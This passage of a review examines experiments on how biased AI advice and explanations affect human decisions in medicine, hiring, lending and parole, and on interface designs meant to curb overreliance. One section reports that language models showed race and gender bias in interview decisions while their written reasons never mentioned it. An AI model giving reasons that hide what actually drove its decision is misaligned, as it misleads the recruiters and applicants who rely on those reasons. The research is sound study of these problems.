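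The weighted average that Rosbach and colleagues fitted to pathologists' estimates shows how the two reasons combine. If people have a bias *b*, the AI multiplies it by *a*, and *w* is again the weight of the AI's answer, then their bias after one round is

(1 − *w*) × *b* + *w* × *a* × *b* = *b* × (1 + *w*(*a* − 1)).

Suppose that people overestimate something by 3 points, the AI doubles the bias, and people give its advice a weight of 0.3. Their bias grows to 3.9 points. If developers then retrain the AI on these new judgements and the cycle repeats, people's bias passes 11 points after five rounds. If they never retrain it, the AI's bias stays at 6 points, and people's bias moves towards that figure but not beyond it. Advice from a colleague with the same 3-point bias as them (*a* = 1) would not increase their bias.

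In medicine, the loop would occur only if a model learned from judgements that an earlier version had influenced. Doctors' notes could contain such judgements without mentioning the AI. A model trained on biopsy results would be less exposed, although doctors still decide whom to biopsy. The loop can also help people. Glickman told The Debrief that interacting with accurate AI improved people's judgements.

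### A rare disease that people learn to expect

A model can also become biased because one kind of case is too common in its training data, which is called class imbalance. People make a related error called base-rate neglect when they give too little weight to how common a condition is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and mammograms detect 8 of those cases but also give false alarms for 99 of the other 990 women. Only about 7% of the women with a positive result have cancer, but many people, including physicians, guess a far higher figure.

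von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied what happens when the two biases meet. They asked 46 people in the UK to decide from a list of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical fever. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. Everyone judged 60 cases with a model trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 with a model whose training data were about 90% dengue. They answered before and after seeing each piece of advice. The researchers selected the cases so that both models were right exactly half of the time.

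Participants mostly resisted the imbalanced model. Their relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 0.12 with it and 0.55 with the balanced model, while their relative self-reliance (RSR) was 0.75 and 0.58, respectively. With the imbalanced model, they kept more of their own right answers but also rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their wrong ones. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the model's bias toward dengue and stopped following its advice.

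Even so, the model seems to have affected what participants expected. Over the 60 cases, they became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice for each case, whereas with the balanced model they became less likely to. If this effect is real, a person can reject most of a biased AI's suggestions and still gradually come to believe that the diseases it suggests most often are common.

The evidence for this is preliminary. Von Felten and colleagues decided to analyse changes over time only after registering their plan, and their statistical model doesn't appear to allow for each person giving many answers. It is also unclear how far the AI built on a bias participants already had. The researchers say that participants showed little base-rate neglect for dengue at the start, since they chose it less often than a cold. But the statistical model's estimate is about 63 guesses of dengue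 for every 100 of a cold, which is a lot for a disease participants had just read was very rare.

### Acquired errors and lost skills

People can also get worse at a task after using an AI that is usually right, because they lack practice. Researchers call this deskilling, and the mistakes it causes need not resemble the AI's. People who have instead learned an error from the AI repeat it on the kinds of case where the AI made it. In the tissue experiments, people made the AI's error and were otherwise almost perfect, so they had learned the error without losing the skill.

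The best-known evidence of possible deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the clinics introduced software that highlights suspicious growths. After the clinics introduced it, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients. The doctors may have become less used to searching carefully. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could also have contributed.

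A lower detection rate could mean that doctors have lost skill or that they have picked up the software's errors. Doctors who had merely become less thorough would miss more growths of every kind, while those who had learned from the software which shapes to ignore would mainly miss the kinds it fails to mark. Researchers could test this by showing doctors the same recordings before and after they use the software, and checking whether the new misses are mostly of those kinds.

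The remedies would differ too. Regular work without AI might preserve a skill, but it would not necessarily correct a false rule, because a doctor can practise a false rule as easily as a correct one. Correcting it requires feedback from a reliable source, such as a laboratory result. Deskilling can occur even if the AI has no bias to pass on. ICENet Blog's *Deskilling and Automation Bias* (2025) gives the example of anaesthetists whose equipment automatically monitors patients and adjusts drug doses. The equipment may make operations safer but leave the anaesthetist less prepared to take over in a complicated case.

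Trainees face a further risk, because they may never develop a skill if the AI does the work for them. Vicente and colleagues distinguish this from experts losing a skill they already had. A trainee who learns with a biased AI could also pick up its error, and would have no earlier way of judging to go back to when the AI is switched off.

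## Hiring and parole decisions with explanations of a biased AI

The labels in the tissue and drug experiments came without explanations. When an AI favours one group over another, its explanations can state that preference or leave it out, which might affect whether people follow the advice and whether they keep the bias afterwards. Researchers have tested both kinds in experiments on hiring, lending and parole, mostly with people recruited online who don't make such decisions for a living.

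### Explanations that leave out gender

Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, asked people to imagine they were hiring managers and choose one candidate from each of 60 pairs. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with an AI's recommendations, and the last 20 alone. Each candidate had scores from 2 to 10 for experience, references, soft skills and education. Only a computer-generated photograph indicated the candidate's gender. The AI favoured men for about half of the participants and women for the others. About half of each group also saw a counterfactual explanation with every recommendation.

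The "AI" was a fixed rule. Fourteen of the 20 pairs had a man and a woman, and the rule always recommended the candidate of the favoured gender. In the other six, both candidates had the same gender, and the rule recommended the one with the higher total score. For the explanation, a program picked a score on which the candidate who was not recommended was lower, and generated a statement that a higher score there would have changed the recommendation.

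Suppose the AI favours men. Candidate A, a man, scores 7 for education and 6 on each of the three other criteria, a total of 25. Candidate B, a woman, scores 5 for education and 8 on each of the others, a total of 29. The AI recommends the man, with the explanation "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." A participant can check that her education score is lower than his, but the explanation is false. The AI would have rejected her even with a perfect 10 for education, and only a change of gender would have altered the recommendation.

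An explanation of a real model could be true and still hide the bias. If a model adds 5 points to every man's total, the man might have 30 points and the woman 29. It would then be accurate to explain that a better education score would have changed the result for her, but that explanation would leave out his bonus. A program that searches for counterfactuals only among the qualifications will never find the bonus.

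### Following a bias without noticing it

After quality checks, 294 participants remained. When the candidates' qualifications were comparable, participants chose the one the AI recommended about 70% of the time. A person who ignored the AI and had no gender preference would agree with it half of the time. Participants would therefore reach 70% if they copied the AI in 40% of these cases and ignored it in the rest.

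Average agreement ranged from 63 to 75% across the four groups, and explanations had no significant effect on it (p = .123). That doesn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The explanations also had no significant effect on how much participants said they trusted the AI.

Only eight of the 294 reported noticing any systematic bias, while 51 tried to work out how the AI decided. Some guessed that it gave most weight to education or soft skills, and others that it preferred the candidate on the left. The question was optional and about a third of participants wrote nothing of substance, so some may have noticed the bias without mentioning it.

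The AI picked the man in all 14 mixed pairs, which an AI with no gender preference would do only about once in 16,000 times. But a person has to keep a tally to see this, and each explanation gave a believable reason for the choice in a single pair. Even true explanations of single decisions may do little to reveal a bias that is visible only across many decisions.

People also follow racial bias in hiring advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people complete 1,526 résumé-screening tasks, with four minutes to pick three of five applicants for an interview. Two applicants were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and one was unqualified. Participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI without a racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90%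 of the time.

Participants followed the AI's biased advice even though it came without explanations. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) quotes Kyra Wilson as saying, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." Because the applicants were about equally qualified, each person who followed the AI could believe they were making a reasonable choice, but the choices taken together were harmful.

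Recruiters at work may do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. More deliberation led to fairer lists. But making a fair list is a different task from spotting what is wrong with an AI's list.

### Choices after the AI was gone

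To see whether the bias outlasted the advice, Kuhl and Bush compared how often each person chose men before and after using the AI. They counted only pairs in which a man and a woman had equal total scores, so that neither candidate was better on paper. This left 130 participants.

People who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the AI had favoured, much as people in the medical tasks kept making the AI's errors. Those who had seen explanations shifted away from it. For example, after the AI had favoured men and explained its advice, they chose women more often than at the start. The difference between the two patterns was statistically significant (p = .003).

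Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations caused reactance, which is resistance to feeling pushed. In their account, the explanations made participants dimly aware of the bias, which led them to overcorrect. If so, the reversal is a new bias, and a company that explained its AI's recommendations might end up with recruiters who discriminate against the other gender.

The rest of the data give this account little support. Hardly anyone reported noticing the bias, and the explanations never mentioned gender, so it is unclear what participants would have been resisting. Reactance should also have made people agree less with the AI while it was advising them, but explanations had no significant effect on agreement. Another possibility is that the explanations, which were always about the rejected candidate, made participants look more closely at candidates of that gender and see more strengths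 in them. The experiment can't distinguish between these accounts.

It is also uncertain whether a reversal took place. The significant result shows that the AI's bias affected later choices differently with and without explanations, but not that the shift in the explained groups was different from zero. The test could have come out the same way if explanations had merely stopped people from picking up the bias. Kuhl and Bush had predicted that people would shift towards the AI's bias, so the reversal was unexpected and needs to be confirmed by a second experiment.

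The measure of each person's bias was very rough. The difference between two candidates' totals had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so only about 8% of pairs would be exactly equal. With 14 mixed pairs in each phase, each person would make roughly one usable choice before the AI and one after it. Someone who happened to choose the woman in the first and the man in the second would count as having switched completely from favoring women to favoring men.

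Such noise doesn't favour one result over another, and a p-value of .003 is fairly strong evidence that something differed between the groups. But each group had only 31 to 37 people, whereas the researchers had calculated that they needed 88 to detect a small effect. When a small and noisy experiment finds an effect, its estimate of the effect's size is usually too high. The researchers also appear to have recruited the four groups in stages, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the explanations.

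An earlier experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin suggests the opposite. According to Goyal and colleagues, participants bid in a simulated rental housing market with help from a biased AI. Explanations made their decisions more unfair, and this effect continued after the AI's predictions and explanations were removed. The two tasks are different, but together the results don't reliably show whether explained advice leaves people more or less biased.

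### Written reasons from real models

Kuhl and Bush designed their explanations to leave out gender, but language models can produce similar ones without anyone planning it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details such as a company's name and culture, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points.

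The researchers then searched the models' written reasons in the settings where the decisions were clearly biased, by keyword and with another language model, and found no mention of race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning also never mentioned the demographic signal for the 63 résumés where changing only that signal changed its decision. Some of these applicants may have been borderline cases where any small edit would have changed the decision, but that would not explain why one group did better overall.

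A reader could confirm every stated reason and still miss the bias, as in the imagined case of a language model that leans towards diagnosing pneumonia in old patients. To find the bias, someone has to run the model on both versions of a résumé and compare the results, which a recruiter normally can't do.

Recruiters also cannot rely on a general idea of whom AI favours. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. A recruiter who learned to compensate for an older model's bias could therefore worsen the bias of a newer one.

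### Explanations that show the biased feature

An explanation can also show the feature that causes the bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied this with 350 people who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers took applications from a real lending website and assigned each one a gender so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. A simple model trained on these data learned to favour men.

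One version of the model used gender directly. The other instead used the applicant's university, which was a proxy (a stand-in) for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanation was a bar chart of how much each feature had pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The model was simple enough for the chart to show accurately how it worked.

Each participant judged five men and five women. The AI predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. Goyal and colleagues measured fairness as

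parity = share of women approved / share of men approved,

so the AI's parity was 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. A parity of 1 means equal approval rates. US anti-discrimination guidelines treat a figure below 0.8 as evidence of unfair impact.

When the chart included gender, people rated the model 0.89 points less fair on a five-point scale than people who saw no chart. When it included the university, their ratings didn't change significantly. To see the bias, they would have had to know that Bryn Mawr, for example, is a women's college, and connect this with the length of a bar in the chart.

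In both versions, however, people who saw explanations made less fair decisions. Parity fell by 0.13 when the chart showed gender and by 0.10 when it showed the university. Recognising that a model was unfair did not keep people from following it. Some wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, but others took on the model's bias. One participant who saw the chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Without explanations, participants who commented on universities relied on their own opinions of the schools.

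Goyal and colleagues think the charts helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions. A general increase in deference to the AI could also explain the result. Explanations reduced approvals of women by 13 and 7 percentage points in the two versions, while approvals of men hardly changed. If participants were inclined to approve most applicants, following the AI more closely would move them towards its approval rates of 40% for women and 60% for men. Women would then lose many approvals and men few, even if nobody accepted gender as a reason.

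### Telling people that the model is biased

After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that decision-makers should keep this figure at 80% or more. In the university version, some participants also saw how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the changes in parity, with asterisks marking statistically significant ones.

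| Comparison | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations, before any disclosure | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias to people with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias and the link between colleges and gender to people with explanations | – | +0.16* |
| Explanations and all disclosures, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

Learning about the bias made decisions fairer among people who saw explanations, most clearly when they also learned which colleges were associated with women. Parity rose by 0.16 because participants approved about 10% more of the women, or one additional woman for every two participants. In the gender version, people also approved significantly more women, but parity did not change significantly.

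The last row matters most to an organisation deciding whether to show explanations at all, because people who had both explanations and disclosures were no fairer than people who had neither. The disclosures mostly undid the harm the explanations had caused. Disclosures without explanations also raised parity slightly, by 0.04 to 0.09, but none of these changes was significant.

The disclosure also included an instruction to meet the 80% rule, so participants may have approved more women to comply, without getting better at recognising unfair predictions. Every group received some disclosure before the second round, so no group shows how people would have changed with practice alone.

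Disclosure sometimes failed completely. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". This was true in a sense, because the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid late more often. That design also affects how to interpret the small loss of accuracy after disclosure in the university version, since accurate predictions depended partly on using gender, which US lenders may not legally do.

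Awareness of unfairness can also lead people to reject predictions they should accept. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl in which explanations that highlighted protected features, such as gender, made the AI seem less fair. People who thought it less fair overrode it more often, even when this made the outcome less fair.

If a developer knows a model is biased, correcting it may work better than warning its users. Karvonen and Marks found directions corresponding to race and gender in the internal calculations of several open models. They moved every applicant to the midpoint along both directions while the model was running. This reduced the difference in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points, usually with little loss of general ability. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the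 internet doesn't have. Goyal and colleagues see disclosure as an option for such cases.

### A display of ethnic bias for parole decisions

Goyal and colleagues disclosed the bias once, between two rounds of decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) put a display of the bias beside every recommendation. They asked 48 people in the United States, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to people with criminal records. Each person made decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with the recommendations plus the display, in an order that varied between participants.

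The profiles came from records of people whom US authorities had assessed with COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Those records contain racial disparities, so the researchers assigned each criminal history to equal numbers of Black and white men and women. A fair decision-maker would then have no reason to treat the groups differently. Each profile also had a name, an age and a photograph.

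The display showed how much less reliable the AI's advice to deny parole was for one group than for the other. The formula is

S = [TP / (TP + FP)] for the majority − [TP / (TP + FP)] for the minority,

where TP is the number of people refused parole who would have reoffended, and FP is the number refused who would not. If 80% of the refusals of white candidates were correct and 60% of those of Black candidates, S would be 20 points. Among those refused, Black candidates would then be twice as likely as white ones to be people who would not have reoffended (40% compared with 20%).

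Bars on the display showed how much each feature, such as the number of earlier crimes, contributed to S. For a real model, Daish and colleagues propose measuring each contribution by shuffling that feature's values among the candidates and recalculating S. If shuffling the number of earlier crimes reduced S from 20 points to 12, that feature would account for 8 of the 20 points.

However, the experiment used no real model. The recommendations were right exactly half of the time for every group, so the advice was unbiased but useless. A random number generator produced the figures on the display. Participants were therefore reacting to reports of a bias that didn't exist, and the experiment could not test whether an accurate display helps people correct a biased AI.

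Daish and colleagues measured each participant's bias as the difference between their accuracy for Black and white candidates, and did the same for men and women. This is a group disparity like the one between light and dark skin in the dermatology experiments, except that it ignores direction, so someone 20 points more accurate for either group had a gap of 20. The average gap by race was 26.6 points when people worked alone, 16.7 with AI, and 11.1 with AI and the display. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The researchers conclude that the display made decisions significantly fairer than unaided ones.

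### Gaps that shrink with more decisions

Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with AI and 32 with the display, because each addition doubled the number of combinations the researchers wanted to cover. The unequal numbers of decisions would by themselves make the gaps shrink.

A completely fair person who is right 60% of the time can still show a gap in accuracy between groups by luck. If she works alone and judges four Black and four white candidates, she might be right about three in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. Another fair person might have the same gap in the opposite direction. Because the measure ignores direction, the two gaps don't cancel out, and the average gap among fair people is well above zero. The gap gets smaller with more decisions.

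Daish and colleagues don't report how large these chance gaps would be, but a separate calculation can estimate them. For a fair person with accuracy *p* who makes *n* decisions about each group, the expected gap is roughly

0.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 4, 8 and 16, this gives about 28, 20 and 14 points. The table uses exact probabilities instead of the rough formula, so its figures are slightly lower.

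| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Reported gap by race | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Reported gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |

Unbiased people who ignored both the AI and the display would have produced almost the same results, so the reported gaps are not evidence that the display reduced bias, or even that participants were biased to begin with.

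Some reported gaps are smaller than the calculation predicts for fair participants. This can happen without unusual fairness because the calculation assumes that every decision is equally likely to be right. Half of each group were reoffenders, so a participant who granted parole to everybody would be right about exactly half of each group and have no gap. Participants who leaned strongly towards granting or denying parole would also tend to have smaller gaps than the calculation predicts.

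Daish and colleagues tested for this problem before the experiment by running a simulation with artificial data, and found that the variability caused by the different numbers of decisions was "non-significant". They don't give the simulation's assumptions or results, and it is hard to see how it could have failed to show a fall from about 27 points to 14. Varying the order of the conditions doesn't solve the problem either, because the display always came with 32 decisions. They could check for the problem by drawing eight decisions at random from each condition, recalculating the gaps, and repeating this many times.

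The other fairness measures have the same weakness, some to a greater degree. For instance, the gap in wrongful refusals when people worked alone is based on only two non-reoffenders of each race.

Daish and colleagues also report that refusals became more accurate. On average, 45% of a participant's refusals were correct when they decided alone, 53% with AI and 63% with the display. But half of the candidates were reoffenders, and with 60% overall accuracy, at least 55% of all refusals must have been correct in every condition. The 45% average must therefore result from how the researchers combined the participants' scores. They may have given a zero to participants who refused nobody, and refusing nobody would happen more often in eight decisions than in 32.

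Two other results don't depend on the number of decisions in this way. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the display and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found the system harder to use with the display, rating its usability 65.2 out of 100, compared with 72.8 without it. When asked what the display showed, they identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, even after watching a video on how to read it.

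## Designs that make people judge before they accept

A display like the one in the parole experiment can only help people who make the effort to use it. Some researchers have therefore changed how people reach a decision, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's, or by giving them evidence without a recommendation. Much of this work builds on experiments in which explanations made people accept more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

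### Explanations from an AI that is no better than its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was much more accurate than the people in earlier experiments that had found explanations helpful. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with explained advice, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Participants would have done best by copying the AI every time, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to accept its advice would have seemed helpful.

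Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighting on the most influential words of a review or a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

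People working alone on beer reviews were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed only its confidence, and 88% when it also gave an explanation. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, they raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

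The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's errors there without help. They also learned the right answer after each review, so Bansal and colleagues think participants may have come to rely on the AI less.

The team also tried an adaptive explanation. When the AI's confidence was below its usual level, the screen also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The AI was right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so doubting it more across all of them would have led people to reject more correct advice than incorrect advice.

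### Three ways to slow people down

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is. To interrupt this habit, they borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where it includes checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis.

Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw this advice immediately, and others met one of three forcing designs:

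- On demand: the advice appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person answered first, then saw the advice and could change the answer.
- Wait: the person saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate from the other two.

| | No AI | Explained advice, shown at once | Explained advice with cognitive forcing |
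|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. On meals where the AI was wrong, people using cognitive forcing were still much less accurate than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also rejected more of the good advice.

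By these estimates, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 5 where the AI was right. If people reacted the same way elsewhere, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time. This threshold is rough because the 5-point loss is a small difference between rounded averages. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than just waiting.

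In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not trust or like them significantly less, or find the task harder. The evidence is therefore mixed for the claim in the study's summary that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. Participants who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. Trust may have led them to accept its errors, or people who noticed the errors may have stopped trusting it.

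To see who benefited, the researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers, but only from 3% to 6% among low scorers, which was not a significant change. Both groups became much better at identifying the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. The inequality appeared only when people also had to find the best replacement. Forcing may help people notice an error without giving them the motivation or knowledge to correct it fully.

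### Mazes with the route drawn in

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer another reason why explanations often fail. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. They predicted that explanations that made checking much easier would reduce overreliance.

In research with 731 people, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze. It was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a coloured line showing the route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

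In small and medium mazes, the line did not reduce overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. A written list of the same moves ("left, up, right" and so on) was no better than no explanation, because it was hard to follow. In a small additional experiment, the line changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

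These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance without cognitive forcing, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. A route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, whereas colour over a lung does not prove that the patient has pneumonia. Every wrong route also had a visible fault, unlike much of the text that accompanied wrong skin diagnoses in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

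Software could make some medical errors easy to check, such as the nonexistent test result in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. If it had to link each test it cited to the result in the patient's record, a doctor could spot a missing result in seconds. The link would not help if the test were real but the AI had misinterpreted it.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues see overreliance as a choice that people make, often unconsciously, by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simple version of this cost-benefit model, a person checks the advice if

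effort of checking < chance of an error × loss from accepting it.

Suppose accepting an error is as bad as spending 10 units of effort. Checking is then worth up to 2 units of effort if the AI is wrong in 20% of cases (0.2 × 10), but only 0.2 units if it is wrong in 2%. Someone who needs 1 unit of effort to check will therefore check the less accurate AI but not the more accurate one.

So more errors can get past people as AI improves. If checks always work, the weaker AI's users catch all of its errors, while the better AI's users miss an error in two of every 100 cases. They are still better off, because they lose an average of 0.2 units per case to errors instead of using one unit of effort to check. To keep them checking, a designer would have to reduce that effort by more than four-fifths.

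The calculation is less reassuring if the AI has a systematic bias. An AI that is wrong in 2% of all cases could be wrong in 20% of cases for one-tenth of patients and never wrong for the rest. Checking would then be worth 2 units for the affected patients and nothing for anyone else. A doctor who knows only the average error rate would check nobody. The doctor also makes the effort to check, while the patient suffers most of the loss from an error, so a tired doctor may check less than patients would want.

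Real checks can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that checking corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that checking spoils, then the value of a check before counting the effort is

loss × (*p* × *d* − (1 − *p*) × *f*).

With a loss of 10, *d* = 70% and *f* = 5%, a check is worth 1 unit when the AI is wrong 20% of the time. When the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a check is worth −0.35 units, so it does harm even if it takes no effort. A design that makes people question every piece of advice may therefore help with a mediocre AI but do harm with an excellent one.

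People's effort would be better directed to the cases where errors are likely. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of 50 reviews were in the half where its confidence was lower. The error rate was 28% in that half and 4% in the other. If each error loses 10 units, a perfect check would be worth up to 2.8 units per review in the lower-confidence half and 0.4 in the other. But a biased model can be wrong with high confidence, as the Michigan trial's pneumonia model was, and doctors could not have used its ratings to tell which old patients to check.

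The experiment with larger payments supports the cost-benefit model. So does another, in which people valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to understand or the maze was hard. The tissue experiments by Vicente and Matute fit the model less easily, because many participants followed wrong labels that they could have checked just by looking. The consequences of a mistake may have been too small to make even that worthwhile. But the model can explain almost any result this way unless researchers measure effort and loss independently.

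### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes removing the AI's recommendation. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and defends that answer. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller described the two to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

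Miller calls software that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". A doctor treating the 83-year-old woman with breathing trouble might enter heart failure as a possibility. The software would list the woman's swollen ankles as evidence for it and any fever as evidence against. The doctor could then ask about pneumonia and compare the two lists. With ordinary explainable AI, the doctor has to work out why the software reached its diagnosis. Evaluative AI keeps the doctor's attention on why the patient is ill and gives no suggested answer to fix on too early.

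Miller's paper sets out a proposal and does not test it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a measure called weight of evidence and tested it on people. The usual formula for this measure is

weight = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true / probability of the finding if it is false).

Suppose 60% of breathless patients with heart failure have swollen ankles, compared with 15% of those without it. The ratio is 4, so the weight is positive and swollen ankles are evidence for heart failure. A finding four times as common in patients without the disease has an equally large negative weight.

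People who used this version made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also rejected good advice slightly more often than the recommendation group, so evaluative AI seems to have the same drawback as cognitive forcing, though here the gain in accuracy outweighed it.

Leaving out the recommendation does not remove a model's bias. If the model has learned an exaggerated link between old age and pneumonia, it will give age too much weight in the list of evidence. A doctor might notice and discount this bias more easily in a list than in colour on an X-ray. But if one diagnosis has much more supporting evidence listed than the others, the doctor may treat it as the recommendation anyway.

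The approach also takes time. Miller recommends it for important decisions that people make infrequently and can think over, which excludes much of emergency medicine and routine screening. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that shows evidence for and against several diagnoses of skin cancer. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that such tools require more mental effort and that people may prefer a recommendation because it is easier.

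Federico Cabitza's group in Milan has proposed adding deliberate friction, meaning steps that make advice harder to accept without thought. In one such design, the software presents arguments for competing diagnoses, as opposing lawyers would, and the doctor acts as the judge. But *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Amaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the group's own experiments on AI second opinions, doctors rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the rejections did more damage. Where that is true, making advice harder to accept could make decisions worse.

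### Source documents beside the advice

An AI tool can also show evidence alongside its recommendation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people acted as fact-checkers. Each saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and its certainty, and participants could open two source documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw written reasons for the verdict, another saw written reasons for how certain the AI was, and a third saw no explanation.

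The AI was wrong about half of the claims. Participants used its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else on the screen.

Explanations reduced how much people read. Without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with written reasons. Many people seem to have treated the explanation as a summary that saved them from reading the source. This didn't measurably harm their decisions, but it could if an explanation left out the passage that contradicted the verdict.

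Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helps people assess AI output. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment had access, so the results cannot show how much worse people would have done without it. In earlier research, people clicked on links to sources only 10 to 28% of the time. In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, perhaps because the documents were on the same screen. The cost-benefit model would predict this, although participants also knew their task was to check claims.

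### Different results on different tasks

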